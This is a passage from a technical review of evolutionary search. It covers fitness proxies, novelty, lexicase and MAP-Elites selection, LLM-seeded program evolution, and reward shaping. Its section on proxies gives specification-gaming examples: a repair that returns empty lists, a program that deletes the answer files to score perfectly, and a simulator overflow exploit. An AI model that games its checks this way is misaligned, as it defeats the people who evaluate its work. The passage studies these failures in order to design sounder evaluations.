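Duarte and colleagues evolved a controller for a robot that had to leave a room, find a teammate in a maze and lead it back. They evolved separate networks for the parts of this task rather than retraining one network, so learning a new part can't overwrite an old one. They then evolved further networks to choose which of these controls the robot. Where a score for the combined task was hard to define, they rewarded a choosing network for activating a suitable part. The complete controller succeeded in more than 90% of trials, both in simulation and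 on a real robot.

This method requires the designer to divide the task and find a score that works for each part. Even for leaving the room, only three of ten runs produced controllers that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The method probably suits tasks with separate steps better than the light-and-holes task, where the robots needed both skills at once.

### Trial and error within one lifetime

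Letting each candidate try several variations during its own evaluation can also make a hard target easier to find. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) shows how this can give a needle function a slope. Its model illustrates the Baldwin effect, the 1896 idea that learning can influence evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 genes, and each gene sets a switch. The target is to have all 20 switches at 1. A gene can be 1, 0 or "?", and a "?" leaves its switch open to learning. Each individual gets 1,000 trials and sets its open switches at random in each one. If it finds the target with n trials left, its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000. If it never finds the target, its fitness is 1. Offspring inherit the question marks but not the settings the parent found.

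An individual with even one 0 can never succeed. If the other genes are all 1, an individual with k question marks succeeds in any one trial with a chance of 1 in 2^k, which gives these average fitness values:

| Question marks (all other genes 1) | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Without learning, every individual except the perfect one would have a fitness of 1. With learning, replacing a question mark with a 1 tends to help, because the individual finds the target sooner. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) describes learning as giving value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless.

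In the first generation, each gene has a 50% chance of being a question mark and a 25% chance each of being 1 or 0. About three of the 1,000 individuals have no 0s, and these have about 13 question marks on average. An individual with no 0s and exactly 13 question marks has an average fitness of about 2.1, so selection can favour such individuals from the start. *How to Shift Bias* reports that the population's average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

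The comparison makes learning look better than it is, because it counts generations instead of trials. The learning population can make up to a million trials in one generation, and random guessing would need about that many on average to find the target, since 20 switches have only 1,048,576 possible settings. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) makes the related objection that a large asexual population can easily find the target without learning.

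The slope also covers a limited distance. Each extra question mark doubles the number of trials needed, so with 1,000 trials the slope becomes shallow at around ten question marks (2^10 is 1,024). On a 50-bit needle, only about one random individual in 1.8 million would have no 0, and it would typically have about 33 question marks, far too many for 1,000 trials.

Trial and error is therefore most useful when running a trial is much faster than generating a new candidate. In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a slow call to the model can produce a program with a few numbers left unset, and ordinary code can try thousands of values for them. This needs no proxy if the target test is fast and some programs need only the right values to pass it.

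AlphaEvolve's search programs, described earlier, similarly use trials that take little compute, but they keep what they find, unlike Hinton and Nowlan's individuals. Georgiev and colleagues score each new program by how much it can improve the best mathematical object found so far. Programs that search broadly may do well early in a run, while later in the run those that make fine adjustments may do well.

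### First candidates from a language model

Language models can also supply the first population. In Dyachenko's ARC-AGI-2 system, a small model running on ordinary graphics cards first described each puzzle's likely rule in words, then chose operations, set their parameters and wrote complete programs. The genetic search did not call the model again.

The model's programs made up 40% of the first generation of 8,000. The rest were random programs that used only the operations allowed for that puzzle, which depended partly on what the model had written. The model therefore narrowed the search space as well as providing starting points. It had supplied between 18 and 73 different programs for each of the four puzzles that evolution solved and the model alone had not.

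Runs with random starts solved none of the puzzles. Dyachenko tried them with the 27 core operations and with all 41, so missing operations probably don't fully explain the failure. The settings changed during development, though, and Dyachenko doesn't treat these runs as a clean control. The runs support using a language model, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from its programs.

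Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, made a more careful comparison. They evolved Python programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among four services with guaranteed speeds and leave the rest for ordinary traffic. Even in the best conditions, meeting all four guarantees would take 80% of the capacity, but the four services may use only 70%, so the program has to choose which guarantees to meet.

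Every method had ten runs, each with the same language model and 64 proposed programs. The table gives the average result on 200 simulated traces of changing signal quality that the search never used. A score of 0% matches the performance of a simple rule with fixed thresholds, and 100% matches that of a reference policy that knows the true current signal.

| Method | Starting program's score during search | Result on unseen traces |
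|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, with no feedback | – | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | – | 32.1% |
| Evolution from the fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 51.0% |
| Evolution from a short greedy program | 0.204 | 58.5% |
| Evolution from a program found by prompting | 0.297 | 42.3% |
| Evolution from a hand-written expert rule | 0.541 | 64.9% |
| Evolution from an earlier evolved champion | 0.678 | 68.2% |

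Even the fixed-threshold rule, which defines 0% on this scale, was a much better start than nothing. This may be because its code included the formula that relates signal quality to speed, which the prompt left out.

A higher starting score didn't always lead to a better result. The 40-line greedy program started with a lower score than the 134-line program from prompting, but evolution improved it much more. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari note that the programs also differed in structure and in the knowledge they encoded, so length may not be the reason. A designer with several possible starting programs could give each a short run instead of choosing the one with the highest score.

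The equal budgets also exclude the work that went into the starting programs. The champion came from an earlier search, and the expert rule needed someone who understood the problem and tuned it over nine settings. The expert rule scored 58.9% on the unseen traces without any evolution, so it accounted for most of the final 64.9%.

Asking a language model for a few dozen programs usually takes less work than designing a proxy, so it makes sense to try this first when the model can handle the language and the kind of task. But if all the programs fail a yes-or-no test, their scores still tie. Dyachenko's search could improve failed programs because it counted correct pixels, and the network programs also had a graded score. With seeding, the designer may not need a score that works on random candidates, but the score may still need to rank programs that are nearly right.

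### Telling the model that a better answer exists

Sometimes a sentence in the prompt is enough to improve the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues found this with Nikodym sets in two dimensions. These sets are made of points in a q-by-q grid where arithmetic wraps around, so lines do too. Every point in the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

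Mathematicians already knew how to construct sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points when q is a perfect square. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, AlphaEvolve's sets leave out about 94,000 of the 104 million points, while the known sets leave out about a million.

Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment, but told AlphaEvolve that a set of the smaller size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known size up to the smaller error term. The hint contained no construction. It may have discouraged the model from refining an inferior approach, or the exact formula may have helped it recall a published construction.

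A hint like this takes almost no effort to write, but someone has to know or suspect that the better result is possible. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, and that AlphaEvolve keeps the gist of the advice while exploiting it as fully as it can. Bad advice could therefore keep the search in the wrong place for a long time, so it may be worth running some of the search without the hint.

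The wording can matter too. In a simpler version of the network task, the best programs had to give up on a guaranteed service when its signal became too weak and free its capacity for other traffic. When Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of the first 20 programs included a rule for this, compared with 3 of 20 when they hedged. No wording led the model to set the threshold correctly, but evolution then found a controller with an effective threshold.

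## Keeping several intermediate goals and behaviours in the population

Staged evolution puts the intermediate goals in a fixed order, and the designer has to decide when to move from one to the next. The search can instead pursue all the goals at once. The population then holds candidates that are good at different things, and the search can build on any that lead toward the target behaviour. This requires a different way of choosing parents, because selection on a single score tends to remove such candidates.

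### Pareto selection

Suppose the lamp is now in a second room, and the robot has to press a button to open the door before it can drive to the lamp. The engineer tests the two steps separately, leaving the door open for the driving test, and records how often each controller succeeds at each step.

| Candidate | Presses the button | Reaches the lamp through an open door | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
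| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

If only two candidates survive, selection on the sum keeps A and C, which have the same skill, and discards B, the only controller that can drive to the lamp. Later generations would have to discover driving again. Giving the driving test more than twice the weight would save B, but the engineer would have to choose that weight in advance.

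Pareto selection compares candidates on each score separately. A candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Here A dominates C, but no candidate dominates A or B, so those two survive. Crossover may then combine their skills, or a mutation may add the missing step to one of them. The engineer doesn't need to choose weights or an order for the steps.

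As the number of scores grows, more candidates are undominated, and the method becomes less able to choose between them. If 100 candidates have random, unrelated scores, about 5 are undominated when there are two scores, and about 73 when there are seven. The problem is milder at the start of a hard task, when most scores are zero, because a candidate that scores above zero on anything dominates those that score zero on everything.

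### A robot and seven lights

A robot might have to turn on one particular light in an arena with seven lights, and need to press other switches first. If no robot in the first generation manages this, selecting on the target light alone runs into the bootstrap problem.

Pareto selection can treat each light as a separate objective, so that a robot that turns on any light has an advantage over robots that turn on none. It can also use only two objectives, the target score and how much a robot's behaviour differs from that of the rest of the population. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* credits Mouret and Doncieux with showing in 2009 that rewarding novel behaviour can get evolution started.

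The second remedy suits designers who can't identify the subgoals of a new task, but they still have to decide how to measure differences in behaviour.

While every robot fails, their target scores tie and selection depends on diversity alone. The first robot to succeed has the highest target score, so no other robot can dominate it, even if the rest of its behaviour is ordinary.

Adding the subgoals into a single score instead could mislead the search. Suppose the quickest route to the target light involves turning on three lights. A robot that takes this route earns three points, while one that turns on all seven lights earns seven. Selection on the sum would produce robots that press every switch, whether or not it helps them reach the target.

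Pareto selection avoids this only if the target score also rewards speed. If that score were only pass or fail, the robot that presses every switch would be at least as good as the direct one on all seven objectives and would dominate it.

### Novelty search

One can also select candidates without reference to the target behaviour. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, which selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The search still tests for the target behaviour, but only so that it can stop when a candidate shows it.

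The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is its sparseness, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. With k = 3, a robot whose stopping point is 1, 2 and 6 metres from those of its three nearest neighbours scores 3. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were very novel when they appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored.

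Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A neural network steered the robot using six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal. One version rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, and a control version assigned random scores. Each run could test up to 250,000 controllers.

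| What selection rewards | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third as many as the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance. Both scores depended only on where the robots stopped, and the other settings were the same, so the difference came from what each search rewarded.

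These mazes are better evidence about deception than about the bootstrap problem, because the first controllers already differed in how close they got to the goal. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* describes an experiment closer to the bootstrap problem. Five robots shared a charging station that could hold one robot at a time, and they had to take turns to stay alive. Only about 1% of random controllers kept at least one robot alive to the end of at least one of ten trials.

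The fitness function gave 90% of its weight to the number of survivors and 10% to the robots' average energy, to distinguish controllers with equally many survivors. Of 30 runs with this function, 10 came close to the maximum score and 10 never produced a viable controller. In some of the failed runs, the robots hardly moved. This saved energy and raised the score slightly, but made them less likely to find the charging station. Novelty search, which described behaviour by the number of survivors and their average energy, consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive.

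Novelty search can help because the steps towards a target may look nothing like it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, studied pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by picking the ones they liked. One line of images led to a skull in 74 generations, through pictures that resembled a crescent, a donut and a dish. When the same algorithm selected images by their similarity to the finished skull, it failed to evolve the skull in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

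This shows that similarity was a poor guide, but not that Picbreeder's users could have produced a skull on request. Users could stop at any appealing picture, and Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target only after it existed. They also report that users who tried to evolve a particular kind of image usually failed.

### When novelty search does not start

Novelty search can stall too, if a coarse description of behaviour makes every known behaviour tie. The seven-light task can illustrate this.

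Suppose the description records only which lights a robot has turned on, and the distance between two robots is the number of lights that only one of them has turned on. A population of 200 robots shows four behaviours. For each behaviour, the table compares a robot's sparseness (k = 15) with its average distance to the other 199 robots.

| Lights turned on | Number of robots | Sparseness | Average distance to the rest |
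|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Light 1 | 24 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Light 2 | 20 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Lights 1 and 2 | 16 | 0 | 1.63 |

Every robot has at least 15 others with the same behaviour, so its 15 nearest neighbours are all at distance zero. Novelty will stay flat until a mutation turns on a new light or one of these groups shrinks. The average distance to the whole population still favours the robots that turn on both lights, which may well be the closest to turning on a third.

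A coarse description doesn't always cause failure. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) divided the hard maze into a grid and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze reliably with only four squares. The next square may have been easy enough to reach by chance, whereas a new light could require a much less likely change to the controller.

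### Selecting on one test at a time

Programs often have to pass many separate tests, and adding up the results causes the same trouble as adding up subgoals. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the tests one at a time. According to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), the computer reshuffles the tests for each parent it selects and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test. It then keeps the best of those on the next test, and continues until one candidate remains. If the tests run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

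Consider three programs and four tests:

| Program | Tests it passes | Total | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Q | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0% |
| R | 4 | 1 | 25% |

If test 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time, only R remains. If any other test comes first, R is eliminated, and P eventually beats Q on test 3. A rule that kept the two highest totals would discard R, although it is the only program that passes test 4.

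Lexicase selection lets specialists survive even if they do terribly on most tests. According to *Particularity* (2023), it has in some settings solved problems that evolution selecting on a single score could not. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) points out that the method can also refine each kind of specialist, because only the best candidates on a given sequence of tests become parents.

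Lexicase selection can take longer than comparing total scores, since choosing one parent may require checking every candidate on every test. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that running the programs usually takes longer than selecting them, so the extra time often matters little. When tests measure distances instead of recording passes and fails, exact ties are rare, so the first test tends to determine which candidate is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase selection addresses this by also keeping candidates that come close to the best.

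Lexicase selection can't start a search that has only one target test, because a test that every program fails eliminates none of them. It is useful when some programs pass some of the tests. A designer could therefore add a few easy tests for partial abilities without deciding how to weight them.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, presented MAP-Elites, which stores candidates in a grid. The designer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and each cell holds only the best candidate of its type. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats these steps:

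1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
2. Run the copy and measure its features and its performance.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant.

A fast, heavy robot never competes with a slow, light one because they occupy different cells. If every candidate fails the target test and performance is scored only on that test, no copy can replace an occupant, but a copy with a new combination of features can still fill an empty cell. Parents come from all the occupied cells, so the search keeps spreading to new kinds of behaviour even when all the performance scores are equal.

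The grid also lets the search change subgoals without a schedule. A copy of a candidate in one cell may be the best so far in a distant cell, which Mouret and Clune call "goal switching". They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. This suggests that candidates for one goal were useful starting points for others.

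The designer has to keep the number of features small, because with ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Some cells may stay empty because no candidate can have that combination of features, so an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean the search needs more time.

### Archives in LLM-driven search

Several LLM-driven systems use these methods to decide which earlier programs the language model receives. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve chooses candidates with MAP-Elites, while GEPA, a 2025 system that evolves prompts, uses Pareto selection. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, uses fixed rules to mix top programs with others that differ from them.

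The model can rewrite a stored program, or the prompt can include that program as an example while the model rewrites another. In the experiment on mimetic operators described earlier, showing the model an archive of earlier attempts led to many more acceptable proposals than showing it none.

EvoX changes its selection rule when progress stalls. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with programs that filter a noisy signal. A good filter has to follow the signal closely, smooth out noise, react quickly and avoid reporting false changes of trend. After 40 steps with little progress, EvoX began to choose programs that were strong on different goals. For example, if the parent smoothed well but reacted slowly, the prompt also included a program that reacted quickly. This phase produced the largest jump of the run, 0.119 points, and the final score was 34.1% higher than with random selection throughout.

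The jump fits the argument for keeping specialists, though EvoX changed its rule several times and this was one case study. Results from complete systems also fit this argument. On this task, GEPA averaged 0.689 with one language model and 0.617 with another, compared with 0.569 and 0.553 for OpenEvolve. But each average covers only three runs, and the two systems differ in more than how they select programs.

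Variety can also slow a search. Liu and colleagues compared fixed selection rules on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible. MAP-Elites lagged behind rules that kept refining the best few candidates. Small budgets may be part of the reason, since their standard 100 steps could fill at most a tenth of a 1,000-cell grid.

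None of this tests whether an archive can start an LLM-driven search when every program fails, because the filters already scored about 0.5 at the beginning. With a yes-or-no target, the features in the grid would have to guide the search, and it is probably safer to base them on what programs do than on their code. If program length were a feature, a language model could fill new cells just by adding comments.

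### The description of behaviour is also a proxy

The main objection to all these methods is that the designer still has to choose what counts as a subgoal or a different behaviour. That choice steers the search, as a fitness function does, and a poor choice can let the search wander indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley's later experiments in the hard maze show how much the choice matters.

| Description of behaviour | Result of novelty search |
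|---|---|
| Final position | 39 of 40 runs solved |
| 200 positions along the route | No significant loss of speed |
| Final position on a grid of 16 squares | About three times slower |
| Distance from the goal only | 11 of 40 runs solved |
| Final position, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs solved |

Distance from the goal is a poor description of a robot's behaviour because robots in very different places can be equally far from the goal, so the search may overlook one that has found the right corridor. Even so, more runs succeeded with a reward for unusual distances than with a reward for short ones.

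Removing two outer walls let robots earn novelty by driving off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then lost nearly all of its advantage over rewarding closeness to the goal, even though rewarding closeness solved this open version in only 2 of 100 runs.

A longer description isn't necessarily worse. Two hundred positions along a route add fewer possibilities than two hundred independent measurements would, because a robot can't jump across the maze between one measurement and the next. Adding unrelated features can make the search much worse. In the charging task, adding the robots' average speed and their distance from the station to the description made novelty search perform significantly worse. The search found many new combinations of speed and distance, but in almost all of them at most one robot survived.

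Including distance from the charging station in the behaviour description can reward robots for running out of charge in different places, though the feature must have seemed sensible. A designer can check for this problem by counting how many of the newly rewarded behaviours differ in ways that matter for the target. If most differ only in where the robot ran out of charge, the description needs to change.

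### Combining novelty with a goal

One reply to the objection is to reward novelty only within limits. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* reviews several ways to do this. In minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate must meet a basic requirement before it can reproduce. This kept the search focused in two maze tasks. However, if no initial candidate meets the requirement, selection is effectively random and the bootstrap problem returns. A later version avoids this by starting with a loose requirement and tightening it during the run.

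Other methods add novelty and fitness together or treat them as two objectives in Pareto selection. Adding them worked better than using either alone in a deceptive box-pushing task, while the Pareto version was only marginally better than pure novelty search in a deceptive maze. Woolley and Stanley (2013) warn in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that even partly restoring a deceptive objective can bring back the deception.

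In one experiment, a person directed the search instead. The person looked at a small set of behaviours on a screen, picked the promising ones, and chose whether to breed from them, run a short novelty search from them or optimise them for the goal. This solved the deceptive mazes with a third to a quarter of the evaluations that novelty search needed, and in much less time, even with a person involved. Like the human judgements described earlier, this method depends on people recognising a promising failure, which is fairly easy in a maze.

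Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, tried to automate the choice of objective by evolving a population of fitness functions alongside the robot controllers. Each function has two weights, a and b, between 0 and 1, and gives a controller the score

a × (1 / distance to the goal) + b × novelty

In SAFE, a controller's fitness is the highest score that any function gives it. SAFE selects the functions for having unusual weights, whether or not they help the controllers. Sipper and colleagues compared SAFE with other methods in two mazes, with 500 runs of each.

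| Method | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal only | 0 | 0 |
| Random controllers | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Fixed equal weights | 307 | 17 |

SAFE clearly beat the search that rewarded closeness, but its small lead over novelty search could easily be due to chance. Fixed equal weights did about as well as evolved ones, so the results provide no evidence that evolving the weights helped.

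The scoring rule probably explains why. Both parts of the score are positive, so the function with the largest weights gives the highest score. Once the population contains a function with both weights near 1, every controller's score is roughly the unweighted sum of its two parts. The weights in successful runs averaged about 0.84 for the goal and 0.99 for novelty. The goal part is also small until a robot has nearly arrived, and is only 0.1 at a distance of ten squares. Novelty is an average distance in the same maze and can be many times larger, so SAFE may have behaved much like novelty search for most of a run.

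Sipper and colleagues had first tried to select the fitness functions for quality, measured by how well their scores correlated with the controllers' distance to the goal. This led the search into the same dead ends as rewarding closeness directly, because when distance is misleading, the functions that correlate best with it are misleading too.

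## How selection on a proxy departs from the target

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal produced robots that scored well but never reached it. A proxy objective can also fail in other ways that need different remedies. Suppose the engineer gives the lamp robot one point for each of the 30 seconds it spends within a metre of the lamp, plus 10 points for touching it.

Selection on a proxy may produce a stranded search, which settles on a high proxy score without ever producing a candidate that passes the target test. If a wide sheet of glass stands half a metre in front of the lamp, a controller that parks the robot against the glass scores about 22 points, and a small change that sends the robot part of the way round the glass lowers its score.

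With the glass gone, the search may find candidates that pass but discard them because the proxy adds more to the score than passing does. A robot that parks half a metre from the lamp for 22 seconds scores 22. One that wanders round the room and touches the lamp near the end scores 12, with 2 for closeness and 10 for the touch, so selection favours the robot that never touches the lamp. This is an outweighed target, as in the earlier example of the robot that pressed every switch instead of taking the direct route.

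The target test may also be faulty. If the evaluator records a touch whenever the lamp wobbles, a robot can pass by ramming the table under the lamp.

### Making success outweigh the proxy

A simple rule prevents the proxy from outweighing the target. The designer scores each candidate by

M·T(x) + P(x)

where M is larger than the range of P, the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. If x passes and y fails, x leads by M + P(x) − P(y). P(y) can exceed P(x) by at most the range, so the lead is always positive. In the example the range is 30. With M = 31, the wandering robot scores 33 and the parked one still scores 22.

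The rule doesn't help a search that is stuck, because while every candidate fails, M·T is zero and the score is just P, whatever the value of M. It also makes a faulty test more damaging, because a robot that passes by ramming the table now outranks every robot that comes close to the lamp without touching it.

Some proxies have no upper limit, such as the distance a robot travels. If P is never negative, the designer can replace it with P/(1 + P), which stays below 1, and set M to 1. The same scaling keeps branch distance below one approach level. Sorting the candidates by T and breaking ties by P gives the same ranking without M. It also limits the hitchhiking that a very large M can cause when selection is proportional to score.

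M has to be larger if T is a success rate. Suppose the engineer runs each controller twenty times and averages the scores. A robot that touches the lamp in two runs and averages 2 points for closeness scores 31 × 0.1 + 2 = 5.1, again far below the parked robot. Each extra success adds only M/20, so M has to exceed twenty times the range of P, or 600 here.

P still determines the ranking among candidates that pass. If the engineer does not care how long a successful robot stays near the lamp, P can be applied only to robots that fail, just as the Capture the Flag score left out distance once a robot had won a game.

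### Falling towers, empty lists and an overflow

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers whose experiments had surprised them. Because the anecdotes were selected, they can't show how often such surprises happen, but they include clear examples of bad proxies, faulty tests and faulty simulators.

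In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, turning potential energy into speed, and some added a somersault to travel farther. The simulator and the speed measurement worked as intended, but the proxy was flawed because creatures could score well by falling instead of walking or crawling. The search became useful once Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

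Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using two bad proxies in a row. The first was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but others produced tall towers that scored well without moving. The second proxy was how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Evolution then produced creatures with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Some of them scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

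Real jumping had already evolved, so this was an outweighed target. A large bonus for passing a jump test would have helped, but such a test is not easy to write. For example, a test that requires every part to be off the ground at once might accept a toppling pole that briefly kicks itself into the air.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

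In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare, so the other programs' scores rose too.

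In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on a cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but solutions that scored as nearly perfect appeared almost at once because the simulator was faulty. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the resulting overflow sometimes made the simulator record the force as zero, which counted as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

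A target test that runs in the same simulator doesn't protect against this. If T asks whether the aircraft stopped with low stress, the overflow makes T return 1, and M then rewards the exploit even more strongly. The designer needs evidence from outside the simulator. (The next section covers how to obtain it, and similar exploits in LLM-driven evolutionary search.)

### The circling bicycle

When partial rewards outweigh the reward for the target behaviour, it is often because a candidate can collect the same partial reward repeatedly. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early and found an exact remedy.

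In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

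In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses a row of positions leading to a goal to show how a proxy can depart from the target. Every step loses 1 point, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each earlier step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each pair earns 1 point. With no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth will eventually earn more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the pair loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

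Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general theorem about Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent moves between states, and its reward and the probability of each next state depend only on its current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

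The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which may be a guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the designer then adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the same policies are optimal with and without the added rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the task to be sure it is safe.

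*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that single steps of a loop may earn positive added reward, but no policy can raise its total return by going round the loop. This corrects a summary of the theorem that people sometimes give, that a loop earns no added reward.

### Why the guarantee gives evolution no help

The reward described by the theorem can't start an evolutionary search, even though it seems to reward partial progress without changing which candidate is best. Adding up the rewards over a whole episode (one run from start to finish) shows why.

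Textbooks usually write T for the length of an episode, but T is the target test here, so let the episode have L steps and pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_L. With three steps, the added rewards, each with its discount, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens for any length, which leaves

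total added reward = γ^L Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the first term can change the best policy. In his example, an agent can end an episode in one of two states. State A gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while state B gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and γ is 0.9, the agent receives 900 for ending in A and 109 for ending in B, so it learns to choose A, the worse state. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, including one where the agent runs out of time.

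The total added reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Candidates that share a starting state gain the same constant, so any that tied before still tie. In the lamp task, for example, γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance from the lamp, so the starting potential is −10.

| Robot | Distance at the end | Total added reward, final potential set to zero | Total added reward, final potential kept |
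|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 10 m | 10 | 0 |
| Stops partway | 6 m | 10 | 4 |
| Reaches the lamp | 0 m | 10 | 10 |

The robot that stops partway earns 4 points on the way and another 6 when its final potential changes from −6 to zero. The robot that never moves earns all 10 at the end. Only the last column gives the failures different numbers, and those numbers are the metres closed, the proxy the engineer started with.

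Setting the final potential to zero can even add noise. If each robot starts at a random distance between 5 and 15 metres, it gains between 5 and 15 points by chance.

In reinforcement learning, the same potential-based rewards can be very useful because the learner doesn't wait for the total reward before updating. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and revises it after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding potential-based rewards to Q-learning has exactly the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and adding Φ(s), the potential of state s, to each initial estimate. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good.

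Ordinary evolutionary search has no table of estimates that such a guess could improve. *AGAR* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about LLM-driven evolutionary search. Fitness is defined for a finished program, and no equation relates a parent's fitness to its children's, so the search can assign credit only by letting some programs survive. A system that evolves learners could still benefit if each learner uses the added rewards during its lifetime.

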